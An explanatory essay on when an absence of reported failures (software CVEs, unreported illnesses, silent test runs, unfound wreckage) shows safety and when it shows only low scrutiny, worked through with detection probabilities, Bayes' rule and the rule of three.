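# When the absence of reported failures reflects low scrutiny rather than safety

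## How a record comes to show no failures

Most software contains libraries, which are packages of code that somebody else wrote and maintains. Suppose a developer is choosing between two libraries that do the same job and wants to know which is safer. The public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, or CVEs, lists fourteen for one library and none for the other.

A software library with no CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) is often one that nobody has audited, though most people would assume it is safer than a library with some. Intel's *The Careful Consumption of Open Source Software*, a guide for programmers by Katherine Druckman, includes that assumption in a true-or-false quiz and marks it wrong for this reason. A library can also have no CVEs because it is small and was written carefully, and having more CVEs doesn't make a library safer. But even widely used and heavily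 revised software can have many. Curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and game consoles, has 188. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), reports that curl also has over twenty billion installations and that its programmers have on average written each line more than four times. A CVE count can't show whether software is safe without some knowledge of how the count came about.

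The same difficulty arises with an AI model whose tests found nothing wrong, or a machine with no accidents on record. Each may be safe, or may have been tested or used too little to reveal any faults.

### Terms

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give engineers a common vocabulary for how systems fail. They define a failure as an event that occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. The cause is a fault, which they call dormant until it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system. They add that many errors never reach the outside, so a system can contain a fault, and even go wrong internally, while its users see nothing wrong.

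In this section, a *defect* is an underlying flaw, whether or not it has ever shown itself. A *failure* is an event in which a defect shows itself. A *report* is an account of a failure or defect that someone gives to the record keeper. *Silence*, or a silent record, means a record that lists no failures of the thing in question.

*Exposure* is how much people have used or tested something, measured in users, hours, miles or queries. *Scrutiny* is the amount and quality of use, testing and reporting that could have revealed a defect. A gadget with a million owners but nowhere to send complaints has had plenty of exposure but little scrutiny. *Detection probability*, or *d*, is the chance that a defect, if there is one, would have appeared in the record by now. It depends on scrutiny, not on whether a defect exists, so a flawless software library can have a very low *d*.

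### From a defect to a reader

Six things have to happen before a reader learns of a defect, and any of them can fail to happen.

A defect causes a failure only when something triggers it. A flat spare tyre causes no trouble until another tyre goes flat. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, that did harm only if a request reached the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment.

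A failure is reported only if someone notices it. Computer scientist David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* documented office machines that changed digits while copying. Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* shows a floor plan on which a room of 21.11 square metres came out as 14.13. The wrong digits were crisp and looked right, and Kriesel told TechNewsWorld that the fault had probably existed for years.

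Whoever notices a problem then has to recognise it as a failure. A diner with an upset stomach may blame a virus going round the office rather than the restaurant. Laboratories also miss cases at this stage. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011) estimated that 25% to 100% of laboratories routinely test for a given germ, depending on the germ, and that the tests' sensitivity ranges from 28% to 100%.

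An injury enters the record only if someone reports it. If a cook burns a hand, runs it under the tap and goes back to work without telling anyone, the record shows no injury. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the main US survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of work injuries and illnesses compared with workers' compensation claims, which are themselves an undercount.

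A failure enters the record only if the record-keeper accepts the report. If a driver complains of a rattle and the mechanic can't reproduce it, the garage may record that the car is fine. Between July and late October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and judged more than 100 reports invalid, duplicate or not reproducible. Most of those judgments were presumably right, but a real defect that appears only under rare timing, like the memory flaw above, can also look irreproducible.

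Last, the reader has to search in the right place. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* reports that Brazil's health system received about 170,000 notifications of work-related injury and disease a year in 2022 and 2023, while the Ministry of Social Security recorded about 651,000. Someone who checked only the health system's records would have found roughly a quarter as many cases as someone who checked the ministry's.

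### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that the chance of a trigger is 0.5, that someone then notices with probability 0.6, recognises a failure with probability 0.8 and reports it with probability 0.3, and that the record-keeper accepts the report with probability 0.7. Each number assumes that the earlier steps went well, so 0.3 means that people report three in ten of the failures they have recognised. The chance that all five steps succeed is the product:

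0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0504

The probability of detection is then about 5%, even though four of the five steps succeed at least half the time. This assumes that the reader looks in the right register. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the probability falls to about 2.5%.

| Step | Chance of success | Left of 1,000 defects | *d* if this step always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something triggers the defect | 0.5 | 500 | 10.1% |
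| Someone notices | 0.6 | 300 | 8.4% |
| Someone recognises a failure | 0.8 | 240 | 6.3% |
| Someone reports it | 0.3 | 72 | 16.8% |
| The record-keeper accepts it | 0.7 | 50 | 7.2% |

Better reporting would raise *d* most. Perfect reporting would more than triple it, while perfect recognition would add just over one percentage point. Ten extra percentage points on reporting would lift *d* to 6.7%, compared with 5.7% for ten extra points on recognition. When rates are multiplied together, an improvement of a given size always raises the result most when it is made to the lowest rate, though that may not be the cheapest improvement. Even perfect reporting would leave 83% of defects out of the record, because half never trigger and people miss or misread many of the rest.

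Public health records do capture cases at rates of about 5%. In Guangdong, China, in 2012, 38.6% of people with diarrhoea in a household survey had sought medical care. Hospitals monitoring for *Salmonella* took samples in 45.3% of their diarrhoea cases and cultured 29.9% of the samples. Multiplying these figures from *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* gives 5.2% as the share of diarrhoea episodes that were cultured, before any losses from tests that miss the bacterium or cases that go unreported.

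The proportion of cases that go unrecorded depends heavily on what went wrong. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimate about 39 *Salmonella* illnesses for each one that a US laboratory confirms and 53 for *Campylobacter*, but only 1.7 for invasive *Listeria* infections, which put most patients in hospital. The *Listeria* figure depends on the assumption that 90% of those patients seek care. The 2011 estimates show a larger difference between two related bacteria. Laboratories had confirmed 287 infections a year with *Vibrio parahaemolyticus* and 111 with the far deadlier *Vibrio vulnificus*, a ratio of less than three to one. After correction for missed cases, the estimates imply around 45,000 and 210 illnesses, a ratio of more than two hundred to one.

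The number of failures on record also depends on who keeps the record. One set of estimates, based on Swedish travellers, put the number of *Campylobacter* cases for each reported case at 47 in the EU as a whole and 40,000 in Bulgaria. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe*, a review that repeats these estimates, warns of large uncertainties, and the Bulgarian figure may be far from correct. But even if it were 400, a short list of Bulgarian cases would reflect little more than how rarely cases were confirmed.

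In all these examples an illness is a failure, and the percentages are shares of failures. One defect can cause many failures, and each is another chance for the defect to be recorded. In the worked example, a failure that has already happened has about a 10% chance of getting through the remaining four steps. If a defect has caused ten failures, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one reaches the record is about 65%. More exposure therefore makes a defect more likely to be recorded, because it leads to more failures. But independence is a generous assumption. People in one office missed the Xerox digit errors for the same reason as people in the next, so a thousand more offices making copies would have raised the chance of a report by less than this calculation implies.

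### Four silences that look alike

The library with no CVEs could have a blank catalogue page for any of four reasons. Reviewers may have examined it and found no defects, or nobody may have ever examined it. Somebody may have examined it with a method that could not detect the defect it contains, or may have found the defect and not published it.

Everyone hopes that a record without failures is *examined and clean*, but that finding applies only as of the date of the examination. In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The scan led to one confirmed vulnerability, and in some areas the model found no problems, correctly in his view. His post prompted a wave of research on curl. By late June the project had published a release with 18 CVEs, its highest number ever, according to AISLE (2026). AISLE has an obvious interest in the story,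 since it sells a code analyser that it credits with finding six new CVEs in curl. Even so, one examiner's good result in May did not mean that others would find nothing in June.

Because anyone can examine open-source code, it is easy to overlook that nobody may have done so. Schneier's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) repeats a point he first made in 1999, that researchers are busy and he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. It also cites a GitHub finding that vulnerabilities in open-source projects go undetected for more than four years on average. If anything, that average is too low, because it includes only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

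The case *examined by a method that could not have found it* is harder to spot from outside, because some testing did take place. FFmpeg, a video library used in most browsers and phones, contained a vulnerability for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times, by Anthropic's count as reported in PiunikaWeb (2026). Running a line checks it only against the inputs the test supplies, so if the flaw needs an unusual input, another million runs with ordinary ones will not reveal it. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) describes a different FFmpeg flaw, which came to light a few months later and had also lasted 16 years despite a long history of automated testing. "Could not" is a little strong for such cases, because a test might have hit on the right input by luck. It is exact for a *blind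 detector*, a check or reporting channel that would stay silent whatever happened, such as a smoke alarm without a battery.

A flaw in EDK II shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart, because the code containing it showed signs of both neglect and scrutiny. EDK II is the open-source code from which most hardware makers build the software that starts a computer. The flaw dates from April 2008 and let an attacker on the network run code on a machine before its operating system loaded. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) notes that the affected part of EDK II had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects, which feed a program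 large numbers of malformed inputs, had targeted it. In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other bugs in the same networking package.

A record can also show no failures because a flaw has been found but not published. Google's security team found an 18-year-old flaw in server firmware in May 2026. Anthropic found it in early September, as it describes in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). The project that maintains EDK II published its advisory on 22 October. During those five months, a search for published reports of the flaw would have found nothing, just as in the eighteen years before, although at least one large company could have described it in detail.

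Delaying disclosure of a vulnerability can be reasonable, because publicizing it before a fix is available helps attackers. Delays can also have more ordinary causes. A PHP developer saw the first signs of a memory flaw in 2024 while fixing another problem found by an outside audit. At the time, nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed repair risked breaking something, the security team worked by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026, outside researchers showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. The fix came out that October, and the PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

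Organizations can withhold much of what they know about failures. Anthropic said it could discuss 1% of the vulnerabilities that its Mythos Preview model had found, which included some in every major operating system and web browser. The public record contained nothing new about the other 99%.

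## When silence counts as evidence of safety

How much a library's lack of CVEs should reassure a developer depends on the detection probability, *d*, and the *prior probability* of a defect, *p*, which is how likely a defect seemed before the developer looked at the record.

### Bayes' rule for a silent record

If 600 of 1,000 libraries contain a serious defect, *p* is 0.6. If *d* is 0.9, the catalogue lists 540 of the defective libraries and misses 60. Assuming nobody files false reports, it lists none of the 400 sound ones. Of the 460 unlisted libraries, 60, or 13%, are therefore defective. If *d* is only 0.1, the catalogue misses 540 defective libraries, and 57% of the 940 unlisted libraries are defective.

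The general formula is

P(defect | silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that a defect exists but was not recorded. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no defect exists. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the silence is if the library is safe than if it is defective. Under these assumptions, silence is certain if the library is safe and has probability 1 − *d* if it is defective, so the ratio is 1/(1 − *d*).

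| *d* | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a defect after silence, if *p* = 0.6 | The same, if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The five reporting steps in the previous section produced a *d* of roughly 0.05. At that value, finding no reports lowers the chance of a defect only from 0.60 to 0.59, so checking the record is hardly worthwhile. The last column is easy to misread. If a library has a blank catalogue page and a 9% chance of a defect, the catalogue seems to have provided the reassurance, but the chance was almost that low before anyone checked it.

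### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often repeat this saying as a warning. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it in 2002 about the lack of evidence for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Taken literally, it conflicts with the formula, in which silence lowers the chance of a defect whenever *d* is above zero and the reader is not already certain.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives a short argument against the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The probability someone assigns before looking is a weighted average of the probabilities they would assign after finding the evidence and after not finding it. If finding a CVE would raise the developer's estimate of the probability of a defect, then finding none must lower it, or the average would not equal the original estimate.

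Stephens (2011) reaches the same result in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* and states its assumptions. The person must start out uncertain about the hypothesis, and the evidence must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given everything else the person knows. Stephens imagines a cabin in the snow. Normally, finding no bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it is not evidence either way. Similarly, if a manufacturer settles every complaint in secret, an empty complaint record is not evidence that its product is safe.

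Stephens's result also applies only if somebody looked. If nobody has checked whether a drug has a harmful side effect, the lack of evidence for one isn't even slight evidence that the drug is harmless. Tuzet, in *On the Absence of Evidence*, a paper on legal argument, distinguishes this situation from having *negative evidence*, which comes from searching and finding nothing. Someone who has searched behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe without finding Robert has negative evidence that he is not in the room, but no evidence about whether he is in the next room.

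So part of the dispute is about words. Defenders of the saying may also mean only that silence can't prove safety, which is true. Stephens adds that the Bayesian argument gives the direction of the change but not its size, and for a silent record the size is usually what matters. Where *d* is 0.05, ignoring the silence altogether is a smaller mistake than finding it reassuring.

### When nobody knows how hard anyone has looked

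A developer who sees a blank catalogue page rarely knows *d*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and that the amount of scrutiny is unrelated to whether the library is defective. Then, of 1,000 libraries, 500 have been examined closely and 500 hardly at all, and each group contains 300 defective libraries.

The libraries with no reported failures include 30 defective and 200 sound ones that have been closely examined, and 270 defective and 200 sound ones that hardly anyone has examined. The developer's library could be any of these 700. The chance that it is defective has fallen from 0.60 to 0.43, but the chance that hardly anyone has examined it has risen from 0.50 to 0.67. If it is defective, the odds are nine to one that it comes from the little-examined group.

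The developer could have reached 0.43 more quickly by using the average *d* of 0.5, but this shortcut works only for the first silence. Suppose another year passes without a reported failure, with the same scrutiny and a fresh chance of detection. The chance of a defect falls to 0.38, whereas using 0.5 again would give 0.27. The second silence deserves less weight because the first made low scrutiny more likely.

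*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that failing to find a good argument for a claim can also count against the claim. Roughly, this works if the existence of more good arguments would make the claim more likely to be true and make someone more likely to have found one. The paper warns against applying this selectively. Someone who notes the lack of good arguments for God's existence but ignores a similar lack of arguments against it has generally left out part of the evidence.

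A software developer can easily be selective in this way, taking comfort from a library's lack of CVEs while overlooking the lack of a published audit. Suppose that 70% of closely examined libraries have a published audit, compared with 5% of the rest. If the developer's library has neither CVEs nor an audit, the chance of low scrutiny rises to 0.87 and the chance of a defect goes back up from 0.43 to 0.52, reversing most of the drop that came from the lack of CVEs.

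### When silence counts against a thing

At a congressional hearing in San Francisco in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, later governor of California, that Japanese-Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the saboteurs were waiting and would time their attack as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor. The United States later interned Japanese-Americans.

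Yudkowsky uses this testimony, from a book by Robyn Dawes, as an example of bad reasoning. A fifth column (an organised group of secret saboteurs) might well hold back for a while, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column. The lack of sabotage should therefore have made Warren less worried.

A commenter on the post objects that there were at least three possibilities: no sabotage attempts, attempts by unorganised individuals, and a disciplined organisation that could choose its moment. The objection has some merit. Suppose the three possibilities have prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30, and would produce a quiet few months with probabilities of 1, 0.2 and 0.9. A quiet few months then doubles the probability of a disciplined organisation to 0.60, because it makes unorganised saboteurs much less likely. Yudkowsky's comparison fails in this example because "no fifth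 column" includes those individuals, who would probably have done something by then.

This doesn't justify Warren's conclusion, though. The example needs a prior of only 0.05 that nobody would attempt sabotage, and the quoted testimony gives no reason for a figure that low. Even then, the chance of sabotage from any source falls from 0.95 to 0.89. Anyone who treats the quiet as evidence of a disciplined organisation must also accept that an early act of sabotage would have been evidence against one, and Warren seems unlikely to have found such an act reassuring.

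Silence can also count against a software library, even when no attacker is waiting. Suppose half of all libraries are well maintained, with a 0.4 chance of a serious defect, and half are neglected, with a 0.8 chance, so the overall prior is still 0.6. If *d*, the chance that a serious defect would have been reported, is 0.9 for the maintained libraries and 0.1 for the neglected ones, silence lowers the chance of a defect to 0.49, compared with 0.43 when neglect and quality were unrelated. Silence can't raise the chance above 0.6 if such a defect is the only thing that could have prompted a report, because every sound library would then be silent.

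But CVEs often describe defects that programmers have since fixed, while the developer wants to know about the ones that remain. Say that 80% of the well-maintained libraries have at least one old CVE, compared with 10% of the neglected ones. A library with no CVEs then has a 0.73 chance of still containing a serious defect, compared with 0.44 for a library with at least one. Having no CVEs is now a bad sign because it suggests neglect. A developer who already knew how well the library was maintained would learn nothing more from its lack of CVEs, because in this example old CVEs are only evidence of how well a library is maintained.

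### "I would have heard about it by now"

Few people do such calculations. They are more likely to reason that somebody would have said so if a popular library were dangerous. A commenter on the blog post *But Somebody Would Have Noticed* illustrates the weakness of this reasoning with an old joke about two economists. One sees a $100 bill on the ground, and the other says it can't be there because somebody would have picked it up. If everyone who passes thinks the same way, nobody picks it up.

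The philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out when this kind of reasoning works, in a 2010 book and in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). A later paper, *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, lists Goldberg's five conditions:

- There is a source that would tend to report on such matters.
- The source reliably uncovers and publishes information of this kind.
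- Enough time has passed for it to find out and report.
- The person has come across no such report.
- The person would have come across a report if the source had issued one.

All five conditions hold in the paper's example. Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim because the newspapers would have reported a war within the hour and she would have seen the story.

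In one example, Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears from a colleague that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He dismisses the claim because he has read nothing about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The colleague is right, but racial injustice has kept such stories from reaching Jim. A newspaper can be reliable about wars and baseball but unreliable about this, so Jim's general trust in his paper doesn't justify dismissing the claim. Similarly, a catalogue of software flaws might cover web browsers well but obscure libraries badly.

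Goldberg also separates knowing from being justified. Victoria knows there is no war only if the conditions hold. To be justified, she needs to be sensitive to whether the news around her works in a way that makes those conditions likely to hold. If her newspapers happened to be unable to publish for that one hour, her belief would still be justified, but it would not be knowledge.

In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) go further, arguing that where coverage is good enough, lacking evidence that would justify believing a claim is enough to justify believing the opposite. They also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that information has to spread beyond whoever first finds it. The 18-year-old flaw in server firmware did not meet that requirement until its advisory came out.

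Goldberg's conditions are a good checklist for *d*, but they either hold or fail, while coverage and time come in degrees. Ten years of silence about an old library deserves more weight than a week of silence about a new one, even though both may fall short of "enough time".

### The historian's argument from silence

Historians face this problem when a document doesn't mention an event. In 2014, the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed that they ask three questions. If the event had happened, how likely is the author to have noticed it? Having noticed it, how likely is the author to have written it down? And how likely is the text to have survived and become known to historians today? Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains and extends these questions.

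Multiplying the three answers gives an approximate *d*, as it did with the reporting steps for a software defect. Suppose a historian initially thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. If each answer is 0.9, *d* is 0.73, and silence raises the chance that the event did not happen from 0.50 to 0.79. If each answer is 0.67, *d* is only 0.30, and silence raises that chance to only 0.59.

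Some scholars doubt that Marco Polo reached China, partly because his book doesn't mention tea-drinking, foot-binding or the Great Wall. Anyone who had been there would surely have noticed some of these, so the argument depends on whether Polo would have recorded them. Waugh, in *Marco Polo's Travels*, thinks Polo probably didn't take notes along the way. Polo told his story in a Genoese prison to a professional writer of romances, who wrote it down and embellished it, so a good deal could have been left out.

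Milstead's own example depends on two authors, Papias and Eusebius. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are lost, so Cassels relied on the later church historian Eusebius, who never mentions that Papias referred to them. McGrew's three questions apply to both men, so there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.95, the argument is still fairly strong, and raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.6, the probability rises only to 0.51. Someone who relies on a newsletter's summary of a vulnerability catalogue is in the same position as Cassels.

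An argument from silence can in principle be arbitrarily strong. McGrew thought it usually weak in written history, but Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, argues that archaeology is often an exception, because people who settle somewhere leave a lot of durable rubbish and a careful excavation will probably find some of it. Wallach also drops the assumption that there are no false reports, since a stray potsherd can end up in a place where nobody lived at the time. If *f* is the chance of such a misleading find and *d* is the chance of finding evidence of a real settlement, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). Wallach's illustrative figures give a ratio of 1.1 for a search for rare fossils, about 1.2 for a single walk across the surface of a site, and nearly 5 for an excavation.

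In the early 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, a mound that scholars generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. She reported no settlement remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the conquest described in the Book of Joshua had not happened there. A larger excavation thirty years later found the same gap. The few stray sherds from the missing periods did not change many minds, because disturbed ground would produce about that many.

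A lack of archaeological finds is evidence only about the places that have been dug. For many years archaeologists found no sign of people in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago, and many took this as support for a late arrival. Discoveries at other sites have since strongly challenged that date. Nomads, who carry little and move often, can leave so few traces that even a thorough dig may miss them.

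### The search for Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. French investigators calculated that the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. Each of the plane's two flight recorders carried a beacon that was meant to emit a sound signal on contact with water. Crews on two ships listened along the intended flight path for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and spring 2010 also failed.

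The investigators then asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck was most likely to be, given what the searches had failed to find. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method, which required a *d* for each search. For the listening ships, the analysts estimated that the sensors had at least a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They used the low end, 0.9, because such estimates had been too optimistic in the past. Earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving.

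If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The analysts gave more weight to the second case and settled on 0.77. They therefore multiplied the probability of every place the ships had covered by 0.23, then rescaled the map so that its probabilities still added up to 1.

They were more sceptical about the air search, which took almost six days to find any debris. Such a long failure was unlikely on their own assumptions, so they concluded that something they did not know about might have gone wrong, and gave a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for most of that time. This meant that *d* could not exceed 0.3, however effective the search would otherwise have been.

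The main map allowed for dead beacons, but the analysts still had doubts, so they drew a second map that assumed neither beacon had worked. In April 2011, after one week of renewed searching, a team found the wreck. It lay in a high-probability part of the second map, in an area the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it produced no signal.

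Stone and colleagues think it would have been better to estimate where the wreck was and whether the beacons were working together, as a single problem. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the wreck is equally likely to be in area A, where ships have listened for beacons, or area B, where they have not. There is a 0.2 chance that both beacons are dead. If they are not, and the wreck is in area A, the ships would hear them nine times in ten. Once the ships hear nothing, the probability of area A falls from 0.50 to 0.22, and the probability that both beacons are dead rises from 0.20 to 0.31.

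Now a sonar search of area B, also with a *d* of 0.9, finds nothing. The probability for area A goes back up to 0.74, and the probability that the beacons are dead rises to 0.58. Finding nothing in area B is a reason to distrust the earlier silence in area A. An analyst who had assumed the beacons worked would have put area A at only 0.50.

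## What a run of tests without a failure can show

There were few searches for flight 447, and the analysts could estimate a detection probability for each one. Testing often involves hundreds or thousands of trials, and the tester usually wants to know how often the item being tested might still fail, as well as whether it has a defect.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) put this question to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations may be very good, but if every operation carried a 1% risk of death, 37% of surgeons would still get through their first 100 without a death.

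### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, the tester can look for the *p* that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

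*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended to doctors in 1983, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. For a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations, that bound is 3%. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule only for more than 30 trials. After 10 trials without a failure, for example, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which gives 25.6% for 10 trials.

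Calling 3/*n* a 95% bound means that if the failure rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower. That probability depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Someone who began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely would get nearly the same bound, 3/(*n* + 1). That person would also put the chance of another *n* clean trials at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about one half even when *n* is 1,000.

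The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share *d* of failures, each trial produces a noticed failure with probability *pd*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). (Here *d* is the chance of noticing a single failure, not the chance that a defect has reached the record by now.) After 3,000 trials with no noticed failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if *d* is 1, but 1 in 200 if *d* is 0.2. In the second case, the tester would need 15,000 such trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

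### What the tester knew beforehand

Winkler, Smith and Fryback object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the rule of three ignores prior knowledge. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which are given to patients to make scans clearer. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk, although a doctor might have had good reason to expect the two to be about equally safe.

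Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper bound is 0.11%. They also tried stronger and weaker priors with the same average, and the bound never went above 0.4%.

They are right that 1.8% is too high for a doctor with those expectations, but 0.11% is somewhat doubtful too. They turned two judgments into a complete prior by fitting a beta distribution, a standard type of curve for unknown probabilities. The fitted curve also implies about an even chance that the new agent's risk is below two in a billion. Few doctors who accepted the two judgments would also accept that implication, which is part of the reason the final bound is so low.

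The other objection to the rule of three is that a cautious bound can make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. Using that rate makes a false alarm more likely and puts Casey's chance of having the disorder at under 2%. Using the average false-positive rate from a prior based on expert advice, updated with the 13,000 results, raises that chance to 5.3%.

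*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that adding bounds together gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose an operation has ten possible complications, and a separate trial of 300 patients for each complication finds no cases. The upper bound on each rate is 1%, so the bounds add up to 10%. But if all ten rates were 1%, the chance of finding no cases in any of the trials would be about one in ten trillion.

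### Failure rates too low to test

An often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to support a claim that the requirement is met. This would take about 340,000 years of continuous testing on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

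Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which programmers repaired the software after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair are weaker evidence that the repaired software is reliable.

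Software is harder to test than many physical structures because one successful test is weak evidence about similar cases. A shelf that holds ten kilograms will hold nine, but a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that adding other evidence, such as good design practice, lets people demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly high enough for the most demanding requirements. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from use, which is one reason for releasing a product in stages.

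Simulation can supply far more trials. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). But the simulated miles provide no evidence about how the cars handle black ice if the simulator doesn't include it.

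### When the check may be blind

The formula 3/(*nd*) works when people miss failures at random. It goes badly wrong when they may be missing all of them.

Suppose two checks each detect 20% of failures on average. The unreliable check has a 20% chance of detecting each failure, independently of the others. The possibly blind check has an 80% chance of detecting no failures and a 20% chance of detecting all of them. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of a defect that would cause failures in 1% of trials. After 3,000 trials with no reported failures, the chance of a defect falls to about 0.25% with the unreliable check, but only to 44% with the possibly blind one.

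If a detector has probability *c* of being unable to register failures, tests on a defective item will show no failures with probability at least *c*. The likelihood ratio in favor of no defect therefore can't exceed 1/*c*, however many trials there are. If *c* is 5% and the initial chance of a defect was 50%, the chance of a defect can't fall below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. To lower that limit, the tester has to examine the detector.

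Even a tiny value of *c* can matter if the tester needs extreme confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) discusses programs that check whether a large number is prime, which some encryption methods depend on. Each round of the Rabin-Miller test has at least a 75% chance of rejecting a number that isn't prime, so after 64 rounds the chance of wrongly accepting one is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, a common security target.

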